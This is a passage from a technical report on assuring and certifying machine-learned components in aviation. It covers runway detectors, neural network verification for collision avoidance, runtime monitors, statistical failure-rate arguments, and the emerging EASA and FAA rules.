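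One of the runway detectors shows how this can happen. Bougacha and colleagues trained it to mark a runway only if the aircraft was within that runway's approach path. In tests, it also marked 4,632 of the 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the path. The researchers reasonably regarded this as good generalisation. If the detector were required to ignore neighbouring runways, the same behaviour would be an unintended function, and engineers could not remove it by deleting a line of code. They could only change the examples, train again and measure the result. When the researchers included the extra runways as training targets, the new detector marked 7,808 of them.

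Repairs are less certain for the same reason. When Boeing found the counter that overflowed after 248 days, its engineers knew what would happen and when. If a detector misses a runway, its developers can add similar pictures to the training set, but retraining can alter every weight, including those that handled other pictures correctly, so they cannot assume that old test results apply to the new network. AVSI warns developers to check how new data affects earlier performance.

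### Pictures unlike the training pictures

A network is hardest to trust when its inputs differ from the examples it was trained on. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway using a camera and a network called TaxiNet. The researchers ran it at different times between 5 pm and 10 pm. The system failed at 6:20 pm as daylight faded, although the network had not changed.

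Dario and colleagues measured this kind of effect by altering 2,212 synthetic test images. They counted the detector as wrong if it missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that matched the correct one too loosely. These are the percentages of images it got wrong:

| Change to the images | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | | |
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
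| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

The researchers built this small detector to try out monitoring methods, and they applied a strict standard for matching the boxes, so its error rates are a poor guide to what a serious product could achieve. It is more informative that random noise worsened the detector's performance far more than fog did. The researchers learned this by testing both, because they had no calculation from the design that would have predicted it. The detector was meant only for clear weather, but a faulty camera could produce noise on a clear day.

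The detector was also wrong on a fifth of the unaltered images, so unfamiliar inputs do not explain all the errors. Some of the unaltered images showed the runway from positions or angles outside the specified range, but the published figures imply that the error rate for those was only slightly higher, at about 22% compared with just under 20% for the rest. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can rarely find out why a network fails on inputs that resemble its training data.

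It is also hard to say what "resemble" means. A wing load of 120% lies between 110% and 130%, and engineers have physical reasons to expect a response in between. Averaging two photographs of runways produces a double exposure that no camera on an approach would normally take. The National Academies explain that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so it is hard to define which inputs a training set covers. Even nearly identical images can be classified differently. Their report shows a picture of a school bus that a well-known network classified as an ostrich after changes too small for a person to notice.

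The National Academies contrast the 5% error rate they call excellent on a standard image-recognition test with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical systems must achieve. The first figure is per image and the second is usually per hour, so the gap can be even larger than it looks for a camera that takes several pictures a second. Combining pictures and sensors helps, and any sensible designer would do so for a landing. But successive pictures of the same runway are very similar, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

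### Why a deterministic network can still be unpredictable

The networks that Durand and colleagues consider do not learn in service, so they are deterministic, and anyone with the weights could in principle calculate any output by hand. Moving a network from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware can change its results slightly, for example through rounding, but engineers can control these differences and test for them.

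Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because it responds consistently to similar inputs. This is usually true, but certification requires predictability in every approved condition. Testing the network on one picture shows how it handles that picture, but may show nothing about how it will handle the next.

Engineers cannot run the learned program on every possible image. The program that limited the flaps had 5,001 possible inputs, and reviewers who understood the code could cover them with three tests. If each colour value can take 256 levels, the number of possible images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than seven million digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless speckle, but nobody can specify which of the rest a camera might produce.

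Developers can get many different networks from the same images by changing the architecture, the settings or the random starting weights. With complete records, they may be able to repeat the training and get the same weights, but they still cannot deduce from the images and the algorithm how the network will behave on every input.

A system that keeps learning in service adds a separate problem, because the aircraft may no longer carry the network that engineers tested. AVSI lists consequences including losing control of the configuration and learning the wrong lesson from experience. Two aircraft that left the factory with the same network could later respond differently to the same runway. The project recommended collecting data in service, retraining the network on the ground and recertifying it before installing it. Most current work in aviation concerns networks that stay fixed.

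### Whether engineers understand airliners any better

Nobody understands a whole airliner either, but each part has a specification, so people who understand different parts can combine their knowledge. When requirements got lost between the 787's suppliers, the review team could trace where that had happened.

Neural networks also have some internal order. The AVSI report describes image networks in which early layers respond to edges and later layers to shapes and whole features. But the National Academies say it is difficult to determine exactly what such a feature includes, so engineers cannot check a network for gaps as they would check a drawing. If engineers understood these features better, networks would differ less from airliners in this respect.

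Airframes can also surprise their designers, as the 787's wing join did in 2009. But engineers had predicted the strain at particular points, so the gauge readings could show that their model was wrong and roughly where. They have no such predictions for the inside of a runway detector. If it puts a box in the wrong place, they know that the network got that picture wrong, but not which part of the network caused the error.

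The 787's batteries are a better example for the objectors, because Boeing had to contain a failure that nobody could explain. Engineers can likewise try to contain a learned component's failures without being able to explain them.

No one checks large conventional programs exhaustively or measures their failure rates at one in a billion, so it would be unfair to reject a neural network just because it lacks such a measurement. But reviewers can read the design of conventional software, which gives them grounds for treating a few tests as representative of many. Those grounds can still be poor. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of the 737 MAX, whose conventional software people trusted too readily because the aircraft had a long history.

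The strongest objection is that engineers can analyse some learned functions thoroughly. ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, chooses its advice using precomputed tables. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in much less space.

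Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for two simplified versions in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Their best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units each and agreed with at least 97% of the table entries. Because the researchers compared the networks with every entry, they also knew exactly which entries the networks got wrong. The comparison did not cover inputs between the entries.

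Others have used mathematical proof, which can cover whole ranges of inputs. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, which each had five inputs and 300 hidden units. Proof becomes much harder as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance in which no method was both complete and able to handle larger networks.

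Collision avoidance also shows that the difference involves more than whether people wrote the behaviour or a computer learned it. No engineer wrote the entries in the original tables, but they follow from an explicit mathematical model of an encounter between two aircraft, which engineers can examine and dispute. Once engineers accept a table, it specifies the right answer for every entry, but a runway detector has no equivalent specification. Bigger computers would make checking the detector easier, but engineers would still need a specification to check it against.

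Given these objections, the argument holds only for functions, such as recognising a runway, that engineers can neither specify completely nor analyse across all their inputs. It does not show that networks in general are unpredictable. Goodloe similarly recommends that developers concentrate on learned components with actionable specifications, and treats the rest as a subject for basic research.

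Durand and colleagues propose a less restrictive method, which leaves the network unexplained and estimates its probability of failure across the operational design domain, much as engineers qualify hardware. They reduce the number of simulated test cases needed by choosing them efficiently. But the estimate is only as good as the simulated pictures, and unless engineers understand how the network behaves between the test cases, a claim of one failure in a billion hours is subject to the same statistical limits as it would be for any other untried system.

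## Methods for bounding a learned component

Engineers who cannot explain a network's outputs can still try to prove that the outputs stay within limits, check them in flight, or estimate how often they will be wrong. They also have to show that the software on the aircraft behaves like the network they examined.

### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

A test covers one input. In formal verification, engineers try to cover a whole region of inputs at once, by stating a property in this form:

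for every input x in region R, the output f(x) is in set S

A program called a verifier then looks for a proof of the property or for a counterexample, which is an input in R that gives an output outside S. If it runs out of time before finding either, the property may be true or false.

The simplest method is to work out the range of values that each unit can take. The following network is invented. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

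h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Over the full range of x, h₁ can reach 2 and h₂ can be as low as 0, so this method shows only that the output is no more than 2. The true maximum is 1. The estimate is too high because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single value of x produces both. Splitting the range into smaller pieces reduces the error:

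| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bounds on the output | Limit of 1.5 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |

The last three rows cover every possible x, so the property holds for every x. No number of individual tests could show that without some knowledge of the network.

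A verifier can also split the problem into cases, according to whether each unit is active or cut off at zero. When x is above 0.5, both units here are active, and the output is 2x − (2x − 1), which is exactly 1. But a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### The collision-avoidance proofs

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises turns using a lookup table that takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after being heavily reduced. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes altogether. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with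 the lowest score.

Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad advisory on an untested input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore checked ten properties mathematically. Its program extends a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. The program tries to satisfy all the constraints together, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when simpler steps have repeatedly failed.

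Reluplex is sometimes credited with proving all ten properties, but the results were mixed:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
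| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Unresolved for 1 network | Not given |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

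The other three properties, each checked on one network, were true. Checking one of them took 50 hours and more than half a million splits, which is still far less work than trying 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable, and the property was wrong. The networks strongly favoured repeating their previous advisory, so they could rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft was far away. A verifier can show that a network breaks a property, but someone still has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

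### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems, but a tool now gets only 116 seconds to check each property of each network.

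The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million and classifies pictures of about 150,000 numbers each. However, the properties checked for such networks are usually narrow. Most concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer.

Even local robustness can be hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that correctly classified 85% of a set of pictures 32 pixels across. The verifier that won the competition tried to prove that each answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 255. It succeeded for 60% of the pictures and reached the 1,000-second time limit on another 14%.

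For a runway detector, a proof of this kind would cover small changes to images that were already labelled. It would not cover the same runway in fog or with worn markings, because these conditions change pixel values by far more than 2 out of 255. Proving that the detector finds every runway in its operational design domain would require a specification of what a runway looks like in pixels, which nobody can write.

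One way around this is to attach a second network that generates the images. One set of problems in the competition comes from a camera-based controller that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. Its developers joined the controller to an image generator, so the combined network takes only four numbers as input. Two give the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and two represent variations in the surroundings. Engineers can then state a property in terms of where the aircraft is. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these match what a real camera would record.

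Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools entered in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once in more than 3,000 cases. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Its developers say they had an AI write the program from their instructions. To rely on either tool for an aircraft, engineers would need to qualify it or check its results independently. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

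Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that an output very close to a limit may fall on either side of it, depending on how the computer does the arithmetic.

### Checking the network in flight

If engineers cannot prove enough about a network beforehand, they can add a runtime monitor, a simpler part that checks the network as it runs. The monitor might reject inputs from outside the operational design domain, limit the network's output to a safe range, or compare the output with another source of information. Engineers develop the monitor by conventional methods. The network may then need less assurance, because its mistakes are dangerous only if the monitor misses them or the aircraft has no safe alternative.

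A monitor can detect some dangers more easily than others. The strongest ACAS Xu turn is 3 degrees per second, so a monitor could reject any command to turn faster. But it would not detect that a turn of 3 degrees per second was towards the other aircraft unless it also had that aircraft's position. A monitor could also reject a detected runway whose position suddenly jumped across the image, but it might accept a taxiway that the detector consistently mistook for a runway.

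Suppose a network produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one dangerous output in 10,000. The combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

A combined failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would be low enough for a hazardous failure condition but a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one. The monitor's miss rate of 10⁻⁴ must apply to the inputs that make the network fail. If the monitor and the network use the same camera, a poor picture may make both fail, and the monitor's miss rate on ordinary pictures would be misleadingly low.

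The fallback also has to be reliable enough for how often the aircraft will use it. If the monitor rejects the network's output once in 100 hours, including false alarms, and a failed fallback would be catastrophic, the fallback can fail no more than once in ten million uses. A stricter monitor misses fewer dangers but usually triggers the fallback more often. During an approach, pilots can fall back on flying the aircraft themselves or climbing away to try again. An aircraft with no pilot would need another system to do this.

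### A safety net for collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues had compared their collision-avoidance networks with every entry in the tables, which cover a grid of possible encounters, so they could add a more complete safeguard. For each of their two simplified systems, one advising turns and the other climbs and descents, they built a "safety net" that stores the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong.

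During operation, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in a stored list of corrections. If the point is listed, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's answer, which the researchers have already checked. This method therefore does not need to detect danger in flight. It also works with a poor network, though the list is then longer.

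The researchers give the results below, in MiB, units of slightly more than a million bytes:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in each network's table | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of advisories that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
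| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Each advisory took less than 50 millionths of a second on average on a desktop processor, while the real system needs about one a second. Most of the second system's memory holds corrections, even though its networks are wrong at only about 2% of the points. More compact storage could reduce the total memory to an estimated 20 MiB.

The researchers compare these sizes with the roughly 4 gigabytes that a table-based ACAS X would need. This overstates the saving, because the simplified problems are much smaller. The system for turns has about 2.2 million grid points and the other has about 36.5 million. At one byte per advisory, a plain list would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets take now. Only the full-scale problem leaves room for a saving. The researchers estimate that the complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points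 in each part of its table, too many for the flight computer with 512 megabytes even at one byte each. They have not shown how well a network would do on a problem of that size.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. In the system for turns, the grid has 41 values for each angle, so neighbouring values are about 9 degrees apart on average. The original systems interpolated between points, whereas the safety net uses the nearest one. An earlier version of the idea used formal verification to check 304,000 continuous boxes of inputs. This included the space between points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The new system for turns also fixes both speeds, at 200 feet per second.

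Within those limits, this is a much stronger result than a low error rate on a test set.

### From errors per picture to failures per hour

Where no table gives the right answers, engineers have to estimate the network's error rate per picture and convert it into a failure rate per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through this conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign.

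The failure condition is minor, because the pilots should already be watching for signs. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 5,000 encounters. With two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours, that is

2 × (2 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ 4 = 10⁻⁴ missed signs per hour

This uses a tenth of the 10⁻³ allowed for the whole failure condition and leaves the rest for other causes.

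The camera supplies 12 pictures in the time available, and the system reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The system therefore misses a sign when the network fails on seven or more pictures. If the pictures are independent and the network fails on each with probability *p*, the chance of missing the sign is

the sum, from k = 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures from 12. If *p* is 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one sign in 20,000. Pai therefore requires the network to miss a sign in no more than one picture in ten. This is a surprisingly easy target, and the limit of one in 5,000 would still be met at 12.4%.

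But successive pictures of a sign, like those of a runway, are not independent. Suppose, as an illustration, that one sign in 100 is badly faded and the network misses it in 60% of pictures, while it misses other signs in 9.5%. The average is still almost exactly 10%:

| | Share of signs | Missed in each picture | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded signs | 1% | 60% | 67% |
| Other signs | 99% | 9.5% | 0.004% |
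| All signs | 100% | 10% | 0.67% |

The system now misses about one sign in 150, which is 33 times the limit, even though the network's error rate per picture has not changed. This calculation still assumes that errors on different pictures of the same sign are independent. If the network either found a sign in all 12 pictures or missed it in all of them, a 10% error rate would mean missing one sign in ten.

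Pai acknowledges that the pictures are correlated, but argues that engineers can still use the simpler calculation to set a requirement, as long as they do not use it to verify that the system meets the requirement. That condition is essential because, as the faded signs show, a network can meet the requirement for pictures and fail the one for signs. Engineers therefore have to test whole encounters.

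Engineers would need about 15,000 separate encounters without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below one in 5,000. This figure comes from applying the formula for failure-free hours to encounters. Such a test is large but possible. If missing a sign were catastrophic and the aircraft met one every two hours, engineers would need about 1.5 billion encounters without a miss.

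The paper also calculates how many samples engineers need to measure the error rate per picture. If the measured rate should differ from the true one by more than 0.012 with a probability of no more than 0.1%, a standard inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The samples must be independent and represent real operation. Twelve pictures of one sign are not twelve independent samples, and pictures taken at one sunny airport are weak evidence of how the component will perform on a wet night at another. The example also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else resembles the sign, and it leaves false alarms for later research.

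### Getting the same network onto the aircraft

Engineers usually train and test a network on powerful computers, using software that is unsuitable for an aircraft. They then convert it into code for a much smaller processor, where rounding can change the outputs slightly.

With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a computer calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0 if it adds first, because it cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. A network performs many additions, and a different compiler or processor may do them in a different order.

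Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, deal with this through an error budget. Suppose a network's average error must be no more than 0.07, and the trained version achieves 0.053. If the version on the aircraft never differs from the trained one by more than 0.017, its average error cannot exceed

0.053 + 0.017 = 0.07

Engineers calculate a similar allowance for each measure the network has to satisfy and use the smallest. They then only have to compare the two versions' outputs instead of repeating the whole evaluation against the right answers.

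For a network that estimates aircraft weight, the smallest allowance was 0.008. The researchers compared versions of the network on 4,288 test inputs. On a processor designed for embedded systems, the largest difference was 0.0000007. More compact number formats take less memory but round more coarsely. The versions with 16-bit and 14-bit integers stayed within the allowance, but the 12-bit version differed by as much as 0.02 and failed.

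The comparison shows that the versions agree on the test set, but they could differ more on other inputs. The researchers used the test set for simplicity and warn that it may not be enough to verify an implementation.

The conversion software is another source of error. Aircraft may need special chips to run large networks, and compilers for those chips often rearrange the calculations in ways that are hard to trace. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler compiler for one such chip. It produces a separate result after each step so that engineers can inspect the conversion. Its developers have run a small image network with it, but only on simulators.

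### A helicopter that estimates its own weight

A project to estimate helicopter weight combines several of these methods. Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight in flight, so operators add up deliberately high estimates for the aircraft, crew, fuel and load. A more accurate weight could improve terrain warnings and estimates of how much life is left in mechanical parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight at take-off from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

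The engineers could not write a formula for the right answer, so they set statistical requirements. The average error had to be less than 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and on 2,110 test samples it was 1.9%. To account for chance in the sampling, they repeatedly drew new sets from the same data and recalculated the error. This gave an upper limit of 2% on the average error with 99% confidence, provided the samples represent real flights. The 3% requirement covers only the average, so a few estimates could still be badly wrong.

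A separate check marks the estimate as invalid if the measurements fall outside the approved domain. The engineers also used interval bounds, the method in the two-unit example, to show that no number inside the network could become too large for the computer to store. To make this proof possible, they replaced some of the network's functions with ones that keep their outputs between 0 and 1. The proof does not show that the estimated weight is correct.

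The final software was required to match the trained version's outputs bit for bit. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format matched on the test set. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding step instead of two. With that instruction turned off, its outputs matched too.

The engineers stored the weights in a separate data file so that they could retrain the network without changing the code. Dmitriev and colleagues demand that developers verify all the behaviour such a file produces, and the engineers did so only partly. They proved that the arithmetic stays within bounds for any weights in a permitted range, but relied on statistics to show that the estimates are good enough.

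### Which assurance levels are within reach

The helicopter engineers assumed that their estimator would be Level C, the level for major failure conditions. Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers have shown some learned components, including one that recognises runway signs, to be compatible with existing development assurance up to Level C. Valot and colleagues noted in 2025 that the guidance being prepared for such components covered only major and minor failure conditions.

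Level C is also roughly where statistical evidence starts to become impractical. A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours, so engineers would need about 300,000 representative hours without a failure to show directly that a component meets this limit. A large fleet could record that many hours while the component ran without controlling anything. For a hazardous condition, engineers would need 30 million hours. The traceability problem that Dmitriev and colleagues identified remains even at Level C, because none of these methods links a particular weight to a requirement.

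To use a network in a more critical function, engineers need either a complete specification, as in the safety net for collision avoidance, or a conventional part that meets the higher assurance level and can keep the aircraft safe when the network is wrong. A review cited by Christensen and colleagues found no single method sufficient at every level.

For a runway detector, the conventional part might compare the detected runway with a map and the aircraft's satellite position, and tell the pilots to climb away if the runway is in the wrong place. The combination makes most sense when the satellite position is accurate enough to reveal that the detector has chosen the wrong strip of pavement but too coarse to guide the landing, because the camera would add little if the pilots could land by satellite position alone. With a position this coarse, the check would catch only large errors, so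 engineers would still need other evidence that the detector's small errors were safe.

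## Rules being written for machine learning in aircraft

As of late 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA has finished general rules for learned components. A company that wants to install one has to agree with the authority on what evidence that project needs, much as Boeing did for the 787's batteries. Both authorities are drafting general guidance, as is a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. So far they are concentrating on models that stay fixed after training and on functions whose failure would be no worse than major.

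### How EASA sorts applications

EASA groups applications by how much the human user still does. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describes four levels. The runway examples below are invented:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts pictures of past approaches into folders |
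| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Draws a box around the runway on the pilots' display |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Steers the approach while the pilots watch |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands an aircraft with nobody on board |

EASA's levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on how serious the effects of a failure would be. A box on a display is only Level 1 on EASA's scale, but if a wrong box could lead the pilots to crash, the safety assessment might require assurance Level A.

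EASA will not accept learned components at assurance Levels A or B for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also limits early applications to offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before installing it. Developers cannot claim a lower assurance level simply because the model is one part of a larger system. If they surround a network with conventional monitors, they will need another reason to relax the network's own requirements.

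### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's counterpart to development assurance is learning assurance, which applies the same approach to errors in the learning process. Developers also have to show that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", works on inputs that were not in its training data (generalisation) and keeps working when its inputs are disturbed (robustness).

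The phrase about performance is a large change. A conventional program that gives the wrong answer for a valid input contains a mistake, but a learned component can give some wrong answers and still meet its requirements. The requirements for Pai's taxiway sign detector, for example, allowed it to miss signs in one picture in ten.

EASA adds a second V, for learning, to the V of conventional development, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the work would go roughly like this:

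1. Define the operational design domain. Engineers start from the system's requirements and state the distances, angles and weather in which the detector must work, and how often it must find the runway.
2. Set data requirements. They specify how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the pictures must be, then check the collection against those requirements. They keep separate sets for training, for adjustments during development and for the final test.
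3. Train the model. They record the data, settings and tools, so that an auditor can trace any version of the detector back to the training run that produced it. They have to qualify the training software only if they want to count its reliability as evidence.
4. Verify the trained model. They test it on independent pictures, including noisy and unusual ones, and calculate a limit on how much worse it could perform on new pictures.
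5. Implement the model. They convert it into code for the aircraft's processor and show that no step in the conversion makes it behave worse.
6. Verify it again on the target hardware. They run the detector on the aircraft's own equipment and check it against the requirements from the first stage. If the processor or its software changes later, they have to work out which evidence they need to renew.

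The verified model, at the middle peak of the W, becomes the specification for the code. Engineers can check the code by comparing its outputs with the model's, as Valot and colleagues did with their error budget. Because engineers cannot trace the model itself back to a written requirement in the same way, their confidence in it depends on the data, the training and the tests.

The fourth stage is the hardest to complete. EASA asks for a mathematical limit on a network's errors, but the National Academies warned that such limits rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. EASA's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to produce one. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) found in *ML meets aerospace* that EASA's guidance describes advanced methods but does not explain in detail how to satisfy its objectives.

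EASA also wants explanations of the model's outputs. Engineers need enough detail to debug the model, and pilots need to understand its advice well enough to use it in the time they have. Where engineers cannot fully explain the model, EASA expects extra safety measures. It asks for recordings of the system's use so that, after an incident, investigators can reconstruct what happened.

### From guidance to European regulation

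EASA set out this process in its concept papers, which are guidance for early applicants. The second issue, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA can apply its contents to a particular project through special conditions, which the FAA also used for the 787.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains general specifications for Levels 1 and 2, with suggested ways to meet them. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

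The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. For AI assurance, developers have to show that the system does its job safely within its operating conditions and that the data are suitable. For human factors, they have to give the user a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. EASA warns in its 2026 paper that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The ethics part includes fairness and the use of personal data.

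The proposal is also a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III of the Act lists requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that these requirements apply to aviation through aviation's own rules. EASA wants to use the same framework later in areas of aviation that Article 108 does not cover.

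The training-industry publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, called the proposal the first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI across all of aviation. According to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*, experts warned that compliance could require significant investment, particularly from companies with limited resources.

American manufacturers favour a narrower approach. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that regulators should judge a model by its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model itself. It also says that bias and discrimination fall outside the remit of aviation safety regulators. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because bias can also affect safety. The FAA gives the example of a pilot-health monitor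 that works better for some ethnic groups than for others, and says its designer would have to show that it works for all pilots.

EASA had planned to take comments for three months, but the consultation did not close until March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had still not published its responses. The second proposal, which EASA had promised for 2026, had not appeared either. It is meant to fit the general specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA lists many regulations to amend, including those for pilots, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and air taxis, so the delay is not very surprising.

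EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

### An industry standard that stops at Level C

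The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C for software, so a developer can follow one process for both. The joint committee wants the same for its machine learning standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the scope of the standard's first edition. The first edition covers only supervised learning models that do not adapt in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above Level C or the equivalent for ground systems. The committee left human factors and information security for separate work.

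The standard treats a model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". For the runway detector, that could include the program that resizes the camera images. This makes sense because a network that works on correctly resized images may fail if another program crops them differently. The objectives depend on the assurance level, as they do in DO-178C. Once developers have verified the model, they implement it under the existing software and hardware standards, which do not change.

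The committee began work in 2019. Its first ballot at SAE International ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. EUROCAE does not expect the supporting information, the worked examples or a report on reinforcement learning until mid-2027, so if the standard appears on time, its first users may have to work without them.

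Both regulators have reservations. EASA fears that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA's concern is more fundamental. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they end up with. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants evidence about:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones;
- what the model does inside and outside its operational design domain;
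- how large its errors are likely to be on new inputs;
- how much statistical confidence the results justify;
- how much a small change in the input alters the output;
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

The authority approves conventional software largely on the basis of how it was developed. Even a careful training process provides less evidence about the result, because reviewers cannot read the network it produces.

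Measuring the model directly is also more practical at the lower assurance levels. About 3,000 representative hours without a failure would support the reference figure for a minor failure condition at 95% confidence. The last item on the FAA's list is harder to satisfy, especially for camera images.

### The American approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system stays fixed in service. Each retrained version has to go through safety assurance before developers install it, which limits how often they can update the system.

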